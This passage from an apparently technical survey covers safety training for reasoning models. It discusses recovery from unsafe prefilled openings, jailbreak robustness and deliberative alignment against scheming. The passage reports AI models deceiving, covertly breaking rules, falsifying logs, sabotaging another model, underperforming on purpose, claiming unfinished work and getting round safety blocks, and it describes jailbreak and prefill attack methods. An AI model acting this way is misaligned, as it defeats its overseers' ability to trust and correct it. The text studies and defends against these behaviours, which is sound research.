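A similar prompt can restore refusals. SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), uses a second model to score the reasoning trace as it develops and inserts "Wait, think safely" if the score falls too low. On one set of jailbreaks, this cut the attack success rate of LlamaV-o1, which reasons about images and text, from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first three reasoning steps was usually enough. The method requires no training, but the second model has to run whenever the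 first one does.

### Pressure from the user

A user can disturb a model's reasoning by disputing its answer, without editing the reasoning trace. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models that were then at or near the frontier. They asked 700 multiple-choice questions and responded to each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagree, an appeal to expertise, and a suggestion of a particular wrong answer.

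Their main score rewards a model for keeping its answer from the start. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer in round $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\sum_i s_i\gamma^i, \qquad 0<\gamma<\tfrac12.$$

Because $\gamma$ is below one half, a wrong answer in one round lowers the score more than wrong answers in all later rounds combined. Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, which lacks this kind of reasoning, but by no more than 0.4 standard deviations. GPT-4o is also older and was trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

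Claude 4.5 was the exception. Although it had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9%, it abandoned its answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it had answered correctly, compared with 30 of 621 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while appealing to expertise was the least effective for most. Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried recording the model's confidence in each answer in the conversation, a defence that had worked for ordinary models. It did not help GPT-5.1, whose accuracy was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% with the measured confidence scores and 98.9% with random scores. The measured scores clustered around 93% and barely correlated with correctness.

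### Following a bad opening

The recovery that von Recum and colleagues observed seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that models follow unsafe openings. In Peng and colleagues' tests, openings from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses by 37 points, but lowered its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, by only 7 points.

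This doesn't necessarily mean that models recover better in mathematics. The small model solved 77.8% of the mathematics problems by itself, so its openings there were probably often sound, but it responded safely to only 14.0% of the harmful requests. A fairer measure divides each loss by the difference between the two models' own scores. A value of 100% would mean the larger model fell to the small model's level.

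| Larger model | Mathematics, own opening → weak opening (%) | Share of difference lost (%) | Safe responses, own opening → weak opening (%) | Share of difference lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 → 82.6 | 35 | 35.9 → 20.8 | 69 |
| Llama 8B | 81.0 → 80.0 | 31 | 57.8 → 45.1 | 29 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.4 → 82.6 | 44 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 38 |
| Qwen 32B | 89.8 → 82.8 | 58 | 72.2 → 35.1 | 64 |

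On this measure, weak openings did similar damage in mathematics and safety for three of the four models. The mathematics figures are rough, since the smallest loss is only five problems. Good openings helped in both subjects. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 91.2% of the mathematics problems when given the 32-billion-parameter model's first 200 words.

Whether the model wrote the opening of its reasoning itself probably explains more of the conflict between the results than the subject does. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, the model usually had its own correct reasoning to return to. In Peng and colleagues' tests, only the prompt came before the flawed text. The prompt may also help more in mathematics because it can contradict a wrong step, whereas a request for a way to steal card details doesn't contradict a plan to do so.

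Bad openings are also a practical concern. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, whose tests included eight commercial models, warns about services that let users write the beginning of the model's response.

### Rewarding a good ending after a bad opening

RECAP, short for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling, trains models on such openings. For each harmful prompt, Peng and colleagues sampled five traces from a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training. They kept one that a classifier labelled unsafe, or the least safe if none was, and cut it to its first 500 words. For harmless prompts, they wanted overcautious openings, so they finetuned the same model on STAR-1's safety examples until it often refused harmless requests, then took openings from its overcautious traces.

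Half of the harmful and harmless prompts receive one of these openings. The model being trained continues each opening 16 times, and a grader scores only the final response. Safer responses to harmful prompts earn higher rewards. For harmless prompts, the reward is 1 for helping, 0 for refusing and 0.5 for an unclear response. Following the opening therefore earns a low reward on both kinds of prompt. Including harmless prompts also keeps the model from earning full reward by refusing everything.

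The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips a prompt if all the attempts fail or all score above a threshold. Let $o_i$ be the $i$-th of $G$ attempts, including the opening, and $A_i$ its advantage, computed as in GRPO. The objective to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)\right],$$

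where

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}$$

compares a token's probability now with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clipping works as in GRPO, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. For a prompt with an opening, $t_0$ is the position of the first token after it, and $N$ counts only the tokens from $t_0$ onwards. The model reads the opening but gets no gradient from it.

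Suppose the prompt asks how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The 500-word opening starts to plan the theft and takes up 650 tokens, so $t_0 = 651$. The table shows four possible continuations with made-up rewards.

| Rest of the trace | Final response | New tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at once that this is fraud | Refuses | 300 | 0.9 | +0.98 |
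| Plans the theft to the end | Refuses | 500 | 0.9 | +0.98 |
| Plans the theft to the end | Gives the plan | 600 | 0.1 | −1.26 |
| Adds warnings but keeps planning | Gives part of the plan | 600 | 0.3 | −0.70 |

The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.36. There are 2,000 new tokens, so the first update gives each token of the first continuation a push of 0.98/2,000 towards higher probability and each token of the third a push of 1.26/2,000 towards lower probability. The second continuation gets the same reward as the first, although its trace never recovers.

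Leaving out the opening makes little difference in that first update. All four attempts share the opening and their advantages add up to zero, so their effects on its tokens would cancel. In later updates, clipping can affect positive and negative advantages differently, and the model could start to learn or unlearn the opening.

### What the flawed openings add

Peng and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that are easy to mistake for harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems without inserted openings. The most useful baseline is DAPO on the same prompts with no openings, because the openings are the only difference between it and RECAP.

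The table gives results for the 8B model. The safety columns show the percentage of safe responses, and XSTest shows the percentage of harmless requests the model helped with. Fortress is a set of 500 expert-written jailbreaks.

| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT with unsafe openings | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
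| STAR-1 | 77.0 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| SFT, same prompts | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 79.23 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |

Models trained with DAPO handled nearly all plain harmful requests safely but were much weaker against unsafe openings and disguised requests. RECAP did better on both. Its gain on unsafe openings is less surprising because its training included similar openings, although those in the test came from a different model. The tests of disguised requests, WildJailbreak and Fortress, contain no inserted openings, so the gains there show that the training carried over to another kind of attack.

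The 14B model improved by a similar amount on WildJailbreak, from 77.6% with DAPO to 91.7% with RECAP. It did not improve on XSTest, where both methods scored 96.8%, so lower overrefusal is a less dependable benefit. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, openings from a small Llama model worked about as well as those from a Qwen model.

Safety scores like these depend on automated judges. The main judge was GPT-4o, while a different model graded responses to harmful prompts during training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting the training grader. Three human annotators also rated 250 responses and found 82.0% safe after DAPO and 92.8% after RECAP, very close to GPT-4o's ratings.

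RECAP worked without the very long traces that accompanied some recoveries in von Recum and colleagues' tests. On WildJailbreak, the 14B model's traces averaged 367 tokens after RECAP and 349 after DAPO. Its traces on MATH500 became slightly shorter.

### How many openings, how long and from where

Peng and colleagues varied the openings in smaller experiments on the 8B model. They used the 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts and added openings only to the harmful ones.

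| Setting | Value | WildJailbreak, safe (%) | Fortress, safe (%) | XSTest, helped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with an opening | 0% | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
| | 25% | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
| | 50% | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| | 75% | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| | 100% | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| Length of opening | 100 words | 73.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| | 300 words | 79.5 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| | 500 words | 83.7 | 83.0 | 91.2 |
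| | 700 words | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Kind of opening | Unsafe | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.6 |
| | None | 63.4 | 70.9 | 92.0 |
| | Safe | 33.9 | 65.9 | 96.6 |

The researchers chose to use openings for half of the prompts, which they considered the best balance between safety and helpfulness. A developer who cared mainly about jailbreaks might prefer 75%, which raised both jailbreak scores by about five points or more and lowered the XSTest score by less than one point. But on a second set of harmless requests, the share the model helped with fell from 94.1% to 90.4%. When every harmful prompt had an opening, safety dropped again, probably because the model no longer practised starting a safe trace by itself.

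Openings of 700 words gave the best Fortress score, but they reduced safety on WildJailbreak and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Differences of a few points may be noise, because the run with half the prompts prefilled and the run with 500-word openings both used the default settings, yet their WildJailbreak scores differ by 4.5 points.

The kind of opening had by far the largest effect. The model trained with safe openings did much worse than the one trained with none, and its WildJailbreak score was less than ten points above the untrained model's. Peng and colleagues explain that the model can earn a high reward just by following a safe opening. DAPO may add to the problem because it skips prompts on which every attempt succeeds, which safe openings make likely.

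The same reasoning suggests that RECAP may succeed partly by supplying harder examples, as well as by teaching models to recover from flawed reasoning. After some training, a model refuses nearly all harmful requests that come without an unsafe opening, so ordinary DAPO has few mixed groups left to learn from. Adding unsafe openings makes the same requests difficult again.

### Safe answers after unsafe traces

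RECAP also withstood attacks that Peng and colleagues designed against it. When the attacker supplied the entire reasoning trace, so that the model had to answer immediately, the 8B model trained with RECAP gave safe responses to 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 70.3% for the one trained with DAPO. When the attacker told the model to start again and inserted the unsafe opening three times, the figures were 97.4% and 69.7%. On five tests with unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, RECAP scored between 78.9% and 88.1%, at least 17 points above DAPO on each, though about 12% to 21% of attacks still succeeded.

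Peng and colleagues attribute this robustness to more frequent self-reflection. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of traces contained self-reflection after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. After an unsafe opening, the model often first reflected well into its own text rather than immediately after the opening. But when the attacker supplied the whole trace, the model could not reflect in writing, and it was almost as safe as when it could. Much of what the model learned must therefore take effect when it writes the final response.

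*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence of this by judging traces and answers separately. A trace counted as safety-aware if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used it as a reason to refuse or change course. After unsafe openings, RECAP raised Qwen3 8B's share of safe answers from 87.9% to 99.4%, but its share of safety-aware traces only from 53.4% to 57.8%. In the 14B model, the share of safety-aware traces rose from 32.9% to 70.9%, so RECAP does sometimes change the trace substantially.

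Zhou and colleagues call any contradiction between trace and answer "deceptive". The term overstates what they measured, since a model that refuses after an attacker's unsafe opening may not be hiding anything. The contradiction still matters if users can see the trace, because the trace may contain the harmful details. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded the trace as well as the answer, 75.1% of the 8B model's traces were safety-aware, while the share of safe answers fell to 97.4%.

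### Practising on the model's own mistakes

RECAP's openings come from another model and stay the same throughout training, so they may not resemble the mistakes the model in training would make. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own mistakes instead. A guard model checks each trace token by token during RL. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the program cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the opening. The model later continues from that opening and is rewarded only for its final response. The store discards its oldest entries, which keeps the openings close to what the current model writes.

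The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts and compared their method with DAPO and RECAP. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

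This is also an independent test of RECAP, with weaker results than the original. RECAP beat DAPO by about five points on two models and did slightly worse on the third, while Peng and colleagues found gains of 14 to 16 points. The prompts and judging differed, which can change scores a lot. The same untrained Llama model scored 24.4% in one study and 48.8% in the other. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

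Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed openings become less useful as models get better at reasoning, because the openings look less like the models' own mistakes. Three models are too few to confirm this, but the advantage of self-generated openings fits the earlier evidence on forgetting, where on-policy text also worked better.

The hardest test used reasoning traces that play down the harm step by step until compliance seems reasonable. After RECAP, the 7B and 8B models responded safely in 2.0% and 10.5% of cases, and after Self-ReSET, in 23.5% and 37.0%. Both methods failed most of the time, so recovering from an openly unsafe plan is much easier than noticing a gradual shift toward compliance.

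### Imitating a correction

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use SFT to teach models to recover from flawed reasoning. They start from what they call the snowball effect, in which a small deviation grows over the course of a trace. To measure it, they had GPT-4o rate every step of each trace from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The average rose from below 1.5 to above 4. However, they had selected traces that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, so the average was bound to rise. Averaging can also make sudden jumps at different points in different traces look like a gradual rise.

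Their training data contains both the deviation and its correction. For a harmful prompt, a teacher model takes a safe trace and inserts a "temptation" to comply, followed by a correction. The original reasoning then continues. For the credit card request, the result might be: "The user wants to steal payment details, which is fraud. But perhaps they are testing their own shop, so I could outline some methods. No, nothing in the request suggests that, and a thief could use the same methods. I should refuse." The excuse about testing a shop is the same kind as in self-jailbreaking, but here it is followed by a rebuttal.

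For a harmless prompt, the teacher inserts a "hesitation" instead. In a trace about how to kill a Python process, the model might briefly treat the question as violent, then realise that it concerns software and help. The full dataset has 800 temptation-correction examples and 200 hesitation-correction examples.

The table compares AdvChain with STAR-1, trained on the same number of examples, and RealSafe-R1, trained on 15,000. All three start from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model. The first three columns give attack success rates and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts each model refused, all in per cent.

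| Training | WildJailbreak | Other jailbreaks | Hijacked traces | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 45.4 | 74.67 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 17.3 | 28.1 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvChain | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.33 | 18.0 |

AdvChain was far more robust than STAR-1 and refused far fewer harmless prompts than RealSafe-R1. It also did little harm to reasoning ability. Accuracy fell by two points on AIME 2024 and one point on code, and rose slightly on MATH500.

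The result on hijacked traces is the least informative about new attacks, though it looks the most impressive, because Zhu and colleagues built that test in nearly the same way as the temptation examples used in training. In both, a teacher model inserted a turn towards compliance into safe traces. The two jailbreak columns are better evidence, because AdvChain's harmful prompts came from STAR-1 and the main difference from STAR-1 was the inserted mistake and correction. The lower overrefusal may be due to the fifth of AdvChain's examples that were harmless requests with helpful answers. The R1-ACT results suggest that such examples reduce overrefusal even without a staged hesitation. In tests with different mixtures, more hesitation examples did reduce refusals, but they also let more attacks succeed.

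AdvChain also includes the temptation in the loss, so the model learns to write the excuse as well as the rebuttal. It would be easy to mask the temptation from the loss, as RECAP does with its openings. Comparing models trained with and without the mask would show whether learning to write the excuse helps the model reject it or just makes excuses more common.

The evidence for RECAP is stronger on the central question because its DAPO baseline used the same prompts and algorithm. AdvChain needed much less hardware. Zhu and colleagues trained on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, while RECAP used 32 data-centre GPUs for its 8B model and 64 for its 14B model. The published scores aren't enough to rank the two methods, because the starting models and judges differ. These studies applied recovery training only to models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how much either method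 would add to a much larger model that already refuses reliably.

### Recovery training for mathematics

RECAP slightly improved MATH500 scores, but the mathematics prompts never had flawed openings, so this doesn't show that it taught the models to recover from mathematical errors. Peng and colleagues leave training with flawed mathematical openings to future work. They point out that many different lines of reasoning can lead to a right or a wrong answer, which makes it hard to know which flawed openings would be useful.

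*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning through a game between two roles. The method starts with questions the model already solves reliably and samples a correct reasoning trace for each. One role replaces a short stretch of the trace with a coherent error, and the other has to reach the right answer anyway. Because the model could solve the original question, a wrong answer mostly means that the error misled it, not that the question was too hard.

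## Training models to reason from written rules

Recovery training rewards a safe ending, but the model has to infer from the rewards which requests count as harmful. Deliberative alignment gives the model written rules and trains it to recall and apply them in its reasoning trace. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at OpenAI for its o-series reasoning models in *Deliberative Alignment*. They argued that earlier safety training had failed partly because models had to answer difficult requests without thinking them through first, and partly because they had to infer the rules from labelled examples.

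### One request through every stage

In one example, Guan and colleagues print a user's request for instructions on making a convincing disabled parking permit, along with o1's reasoning. If this request were used in training, it would go through four stages.

In the first stage, the model answers with the rules in its prompt. The request carries a category label. For example, a request for help forging an official document is labelled illicit behaviour. The detailed rules for one category take up 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, so the prompt includes them only for the request's category and summarises the others. The rules for illicit behaviour allow historical descriptions and translations of illicit material but not advice that helps someone commit a crime. A style guide limits refusals to a brief apology. The prompt also tells the model to cite the rules that apply. The model has had no safety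 training at this point, so it depends on the prompt. For the forgery request, it might write: "The user wants to forge an official document. The policy disallows advice that facilitates wrongdoing, so I should refuse briefly."

In the second stage, another reasoning model reads the same rules and scores the trace and the answer several times. OpenAI uses only the lowest score, because any single reading might miss a problem, and keeps the examples where that score is high.

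The third stage is SFT with the rules removed from the prompt, a form of context distillation. The model sees only the question about the permit and learns to produce a trace that includes the relevant rule. OpenAI mixes these examples with ordinary training data for other abilities.

In the last stage, RL, the model answers without seeing the rules, and the judge uses them to score the answer. This time the judge can't see the trace, because OpenAI wanted to avoid rewarding traces that merely look good to a judge. The model can therefore earn full reward without mentioning the policy in its trace, as long as its answer complies. OpenAI used the SFT stage for all its o-series models at the time but added this RL reward only for o1 and o3-mini.

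In its trace for the permit request, o1 identifies a forgery, recalls that the policy disallows help with wrongdoing, and concludes that it should refuse. Its answer is a one-sentence apology.

### The original claims

The 2024 results compared the new models with GPT-4o, an ordinary model. The table shows percentages, and higher is better. The jailbreak score comes from 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in 35 ways, and counts only the most effective tenth of disguises for each request.

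| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against the strongest jailbreaks | 37 | 66 | 88 |
| Harmless XSTest requests not refused | 88 | 97.6 | 93 |
| Permitted translations and similar tasks not refused | 28 | 72 | 89 |
| Correct style in answers about self-harm | 4 | 1 | 92 |

Guan and colleagues concluded that the method made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to overrefuse. o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test in the table, but it refused more XSTest requests than o1-preview did. The style scores exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI changed its style guidelines after training o1-preview, so GPT-4o and o1-preview were graded on rules they had not been trained on.

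GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than safety training. A better-controlled experiment used a variant of the smaller o1-mini and removed the safety data from SFT, RL or both. Using the safety data in only one stage gave results between those of no safety training and the full method, so both stages contributed. In this experiment, safety training increased overrefusal. A model without safety training that had summaries of all the policies in its prompt did worse than the fully trained model, especially on style.

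To test whether safety training generalises out of distribution, the researchers removed all non-English and encoded examples from the safety data. Encoding a request, for instance by shifting every letter 13 places, is a common way to disguise it. The model trained on the remaining data handled encoded jailbreaks correctly 97% of the time, compared with 95% after training on all the data and 65% with no safety training. On translated jailbreaks, the figures were 69%, 68% and 44% respectively. The rest of the model's training had included other languages and encodings, so only its safety behaviour had to generalise to them.

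It is less clear whether the written rules caused this. After the full training, traces referred to the right policy for 75% of requests that called for a refusal, up from 27%. But no run used the same prompts with traces that included reasoning about harm but didn't cite a policy, which would show how much the text of the rules adds beyond general safety reasoning.

### Old behaviour under new reasoning

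Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried deliberative alignment on open models. They trained six ordinary student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on traces from teacher reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, but the 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability when trained on traces from a very weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

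The trained students were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had led to an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses also stayed closer to the student's original behaviour. For each response $r$, the researchers compared the activations of the trained and original models at its last token:

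$$s(r)=\frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction, and unsafe responses tended to score higher. Picking the lowest-scoring of eight responses cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average after SFT, and by 22% to 48% after RL. It also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 11%. These students learned through a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the old behaviour than full finetuning would, but a model that has learned to reason about rules can still sometimes behave as it did before.

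### A specification against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, applied the method to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) points out that success is unusually hard to recognise because the measured rate of scheming falls whether training removes it or teaches the model to hide it. Apollo therefore required that the effect extend far beyond the training situations, not depend on whether the model believes it is in a test, and overcome misaligned goals that the model already has.

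OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures covert actions because current models don't pursue secret plans over long periods. It defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Under the short version of its rules, the model must not take covert actions or deceive strategically, must report violations, and must assume that doubtful cases are violations. If it can't comply, it should refuse and escalate the problem to a human. Further principles rule out exceptions for unfamiliar situations and justifications such as the greater good.

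In the training data that *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes, each core task gives the model work it can't complete without breaking a rule. Suppose an agent has to finish a sales report, but the missing figures are only in the payroll folder, which it isn't allowed to open. The covert action is to open the folder without saying so, and the desired action is to stop and explain the conflict. To prevent overrefusal, the data also includes nearly identical tasks that can be completed honestly. In the sales report example, the figures would also be in a folder the agent is allowed to open.

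The researchers started from the released versions of o3 and o4-mini. They collected attempts with the rules in the prompt and kept those in which the model both acted honestly and reasoned from the rules. They then used SFT to train the models on these attempts without the rules in the prompt. Finally, they ran RL on similar tasks, with rewards that depended only on the model's actions.

### Tests far from the training tasks

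The 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, covered sabotage, reward hacking, deliberate underperformance and other behaviour that the training tasks did not include. Different researchers built them separately from the training data. In one, the agent records measurements that exceed a legal limit and could falsify the log. In another, it faces an impossible coding task and could claim to have finished it.

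| | o3 before (%) | o3 after (%) | o4-mini before (%) | o4-mini after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Traces that mention a test | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

Training on one narrow kind of rule-breaking thus reduced covert actions about thirtyfold in quite different settings. About six researchers spent several days reading every flagged trace, and they confirmed a case only if the reasoning clearly showed an intention to deceive. This strict count would miss a model that had learned to deceive without writing down its intention. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the relative reduction about the same.

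In the remaining cases, the model ignored the rules in some traces and cited them in others but lied anyway. In a few, it invented a rule that permitted the lie. Hobbhahn compares this to motivated reasoning, and it resembles the excuses that Yong and Bach found in self-jailbreaking.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use, where a typical deception is a false claim to have fixed the user's code. The rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with a 97% reduction for o3 on the main evaluations. OpenAI does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. The two figures come from different grading methods, and a false claim of success may have little in common with the rule-breaking in training. The model may also have been less likely to suspect that an ordinary conversation was a test.

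### When the model suspects a test

To test whether such suspicions change behaviour, the researchers edited o3's traces. They removed statements that it was probably in a test and had it continue until it produced reasoning without any. According to Hobbhahn, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. Adding such statements to traces that lacked them lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. The suspicion therefore affects what o3 does but doesn't fully determine it, and nobody has explained why adding the statements had a weaker effect than removing them.

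Stated suspicion of being tested is too rare to explain most of o3's improvement. After training, only 4.5% of its traces mentioned a test. Even if all of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the covert action rate fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, so stated suspicion could explain most of its improvement. These limits exclude vague remarks such as "this might be a simulation", which the researchers did not count, and any suspicion that did not appear in the traces.

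Later evidence on the effect of stated suspicion is mixed. In studies reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusal rates for Kimi K2.5. A more direct method is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, did this with a note at the start of the prompt. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tried.

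In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, Apollo Research reported that the model took fewer covert actions when it mentioned a test, and took this as a sign that it behaved well because it was being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* withdraws that interpretation because the correlation came from differences between environments. Those that prompted more remarks about testing also tended to have fewer covert actions. Within most environments there was no significant correlation. In one, GPT-5 acted covertly more often when it mentioned a test, because it thought harder about the ethical conflict in the samples where it then acted covertly.

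*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that knowledge about evaluations acquired in training may make models safer even when their reasoning traces don't mention it. Low rates of stated suspicion are therefore only weak evidence that evaluation awareness isn't affecting a model's behavior.

### Existing goals and later training

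To test the requirement about existing goals, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5. o4-mini never had access to the real GPT-5, only to its name. This training also made o4-mini more deceptive in tasks unrelated to GPT-5. The researchers then applied the usual anti-scheming training.

Anti-scheming training suppressed most of the sabotage, but when testers deliberately provoked the model, it still sometimes put the hidden goal above the rules. Hobbhahn describes some runs in which the model announced that it would sabotage GPT-5, did so, and then emailed people to tell them. Open sabotage is easier to stop, but these runs show that a model can adopt a rule against deception without giving up the goal that the deception served. The test was also easy, because nobody had trained the model to resist correction. A model that pretended to comply during anti-scheming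 training would be harder to change.

The gains mostly survived further training for capabilities. The researchers gave the trained o4-mini more RL, largely on coding, using over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model cited the rules in 65.8% of traces, down from 81.5%. In some traces, it now acknowledged that a covert action was wrong but gave priority to finishing the task. Apollo suggests alternating safety and capabilities training, though it has not shown that this works better.

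### Following the rule or pleasing the grader

A model that has adopted the rule should stay honest regardless of who it believes is watching, while one that has learned to recognise tests should be honest only when it expects honesty to earn a good score. Because SFT trained the model to cite the rules, its citations are little help in telling which explanation is correct.

Models pick up some of their habit of thinking about graders from ordinary RL. In the run that produced o3, before any safety training, the share of traces that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how a broader category, any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, changed between the end of that run and o3's release.

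| Test | Reasoning about oversight (%) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 → 58.3 | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

The first row fits both explanations. The model may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account. The last row shows that thinking about oversight doesn't always improve behaviour. In that test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, so it has a reason to consider both the consequences and the chance of getting caught.

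A better way to separate the explanations is to change what the model believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with two copies of the same model. They finetuned one on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse. They used training because a statement in the prompt could itself look like a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference

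$$\Delta = P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards completion})-P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards honesty}).$$

If a model's behavior depends only on the promise, $\Delta$ is near zero and both probabilities are low. For an early checkpoint of o3's capabilities training, the probabilities were 40% and 24%, so $\Delta$ was 16 points. For a late checkpoint, they were 87% and 9%, so $\Delta$ was 78 points. RL had made the model's honesty depend much more on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

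Neither checkpoint had received safety training, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right for the models trained against scheming. The most direct way to find out would be to run the same test on those models before and after that training. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from the stress test, where the training generalised significantly worse if the model was more aware of its graders during training.

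A model can also come to behave differently under oversight without suspecting that it is being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) used RL to enforce an ordinary business rule that made a model less helpful to certain users, against the model's inclination. The training never rewarded scheming, but it could still widen the difference between the model's behaviour with and without oversight. Measured evaluation awareness stayed near zero throughout.

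### The problem in current models

Remarks about testing have become far more common since the stress test. Hobbhahn reported a rate of 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Apollo's strictest measure. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate Apollo had seen by then.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several attempts to test alignment despite this. OpenAI still teaches its models from written principles, now by working through many examples of how its Model Spec applies. Two of the evaluations were created after Astra was trained, so it could not have practised on them. In one, a second model had just blocked an unsafe command, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the models met a warning such as an access error, and the rate of attempts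 to get round it fell from 64% for Sol to 19% for Astra.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write the next turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's traces showed awareness of being evaluated more often (9.6% compared with 2.8%), but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, so awareness stated in the traces can't explain the improvement on these tasks.

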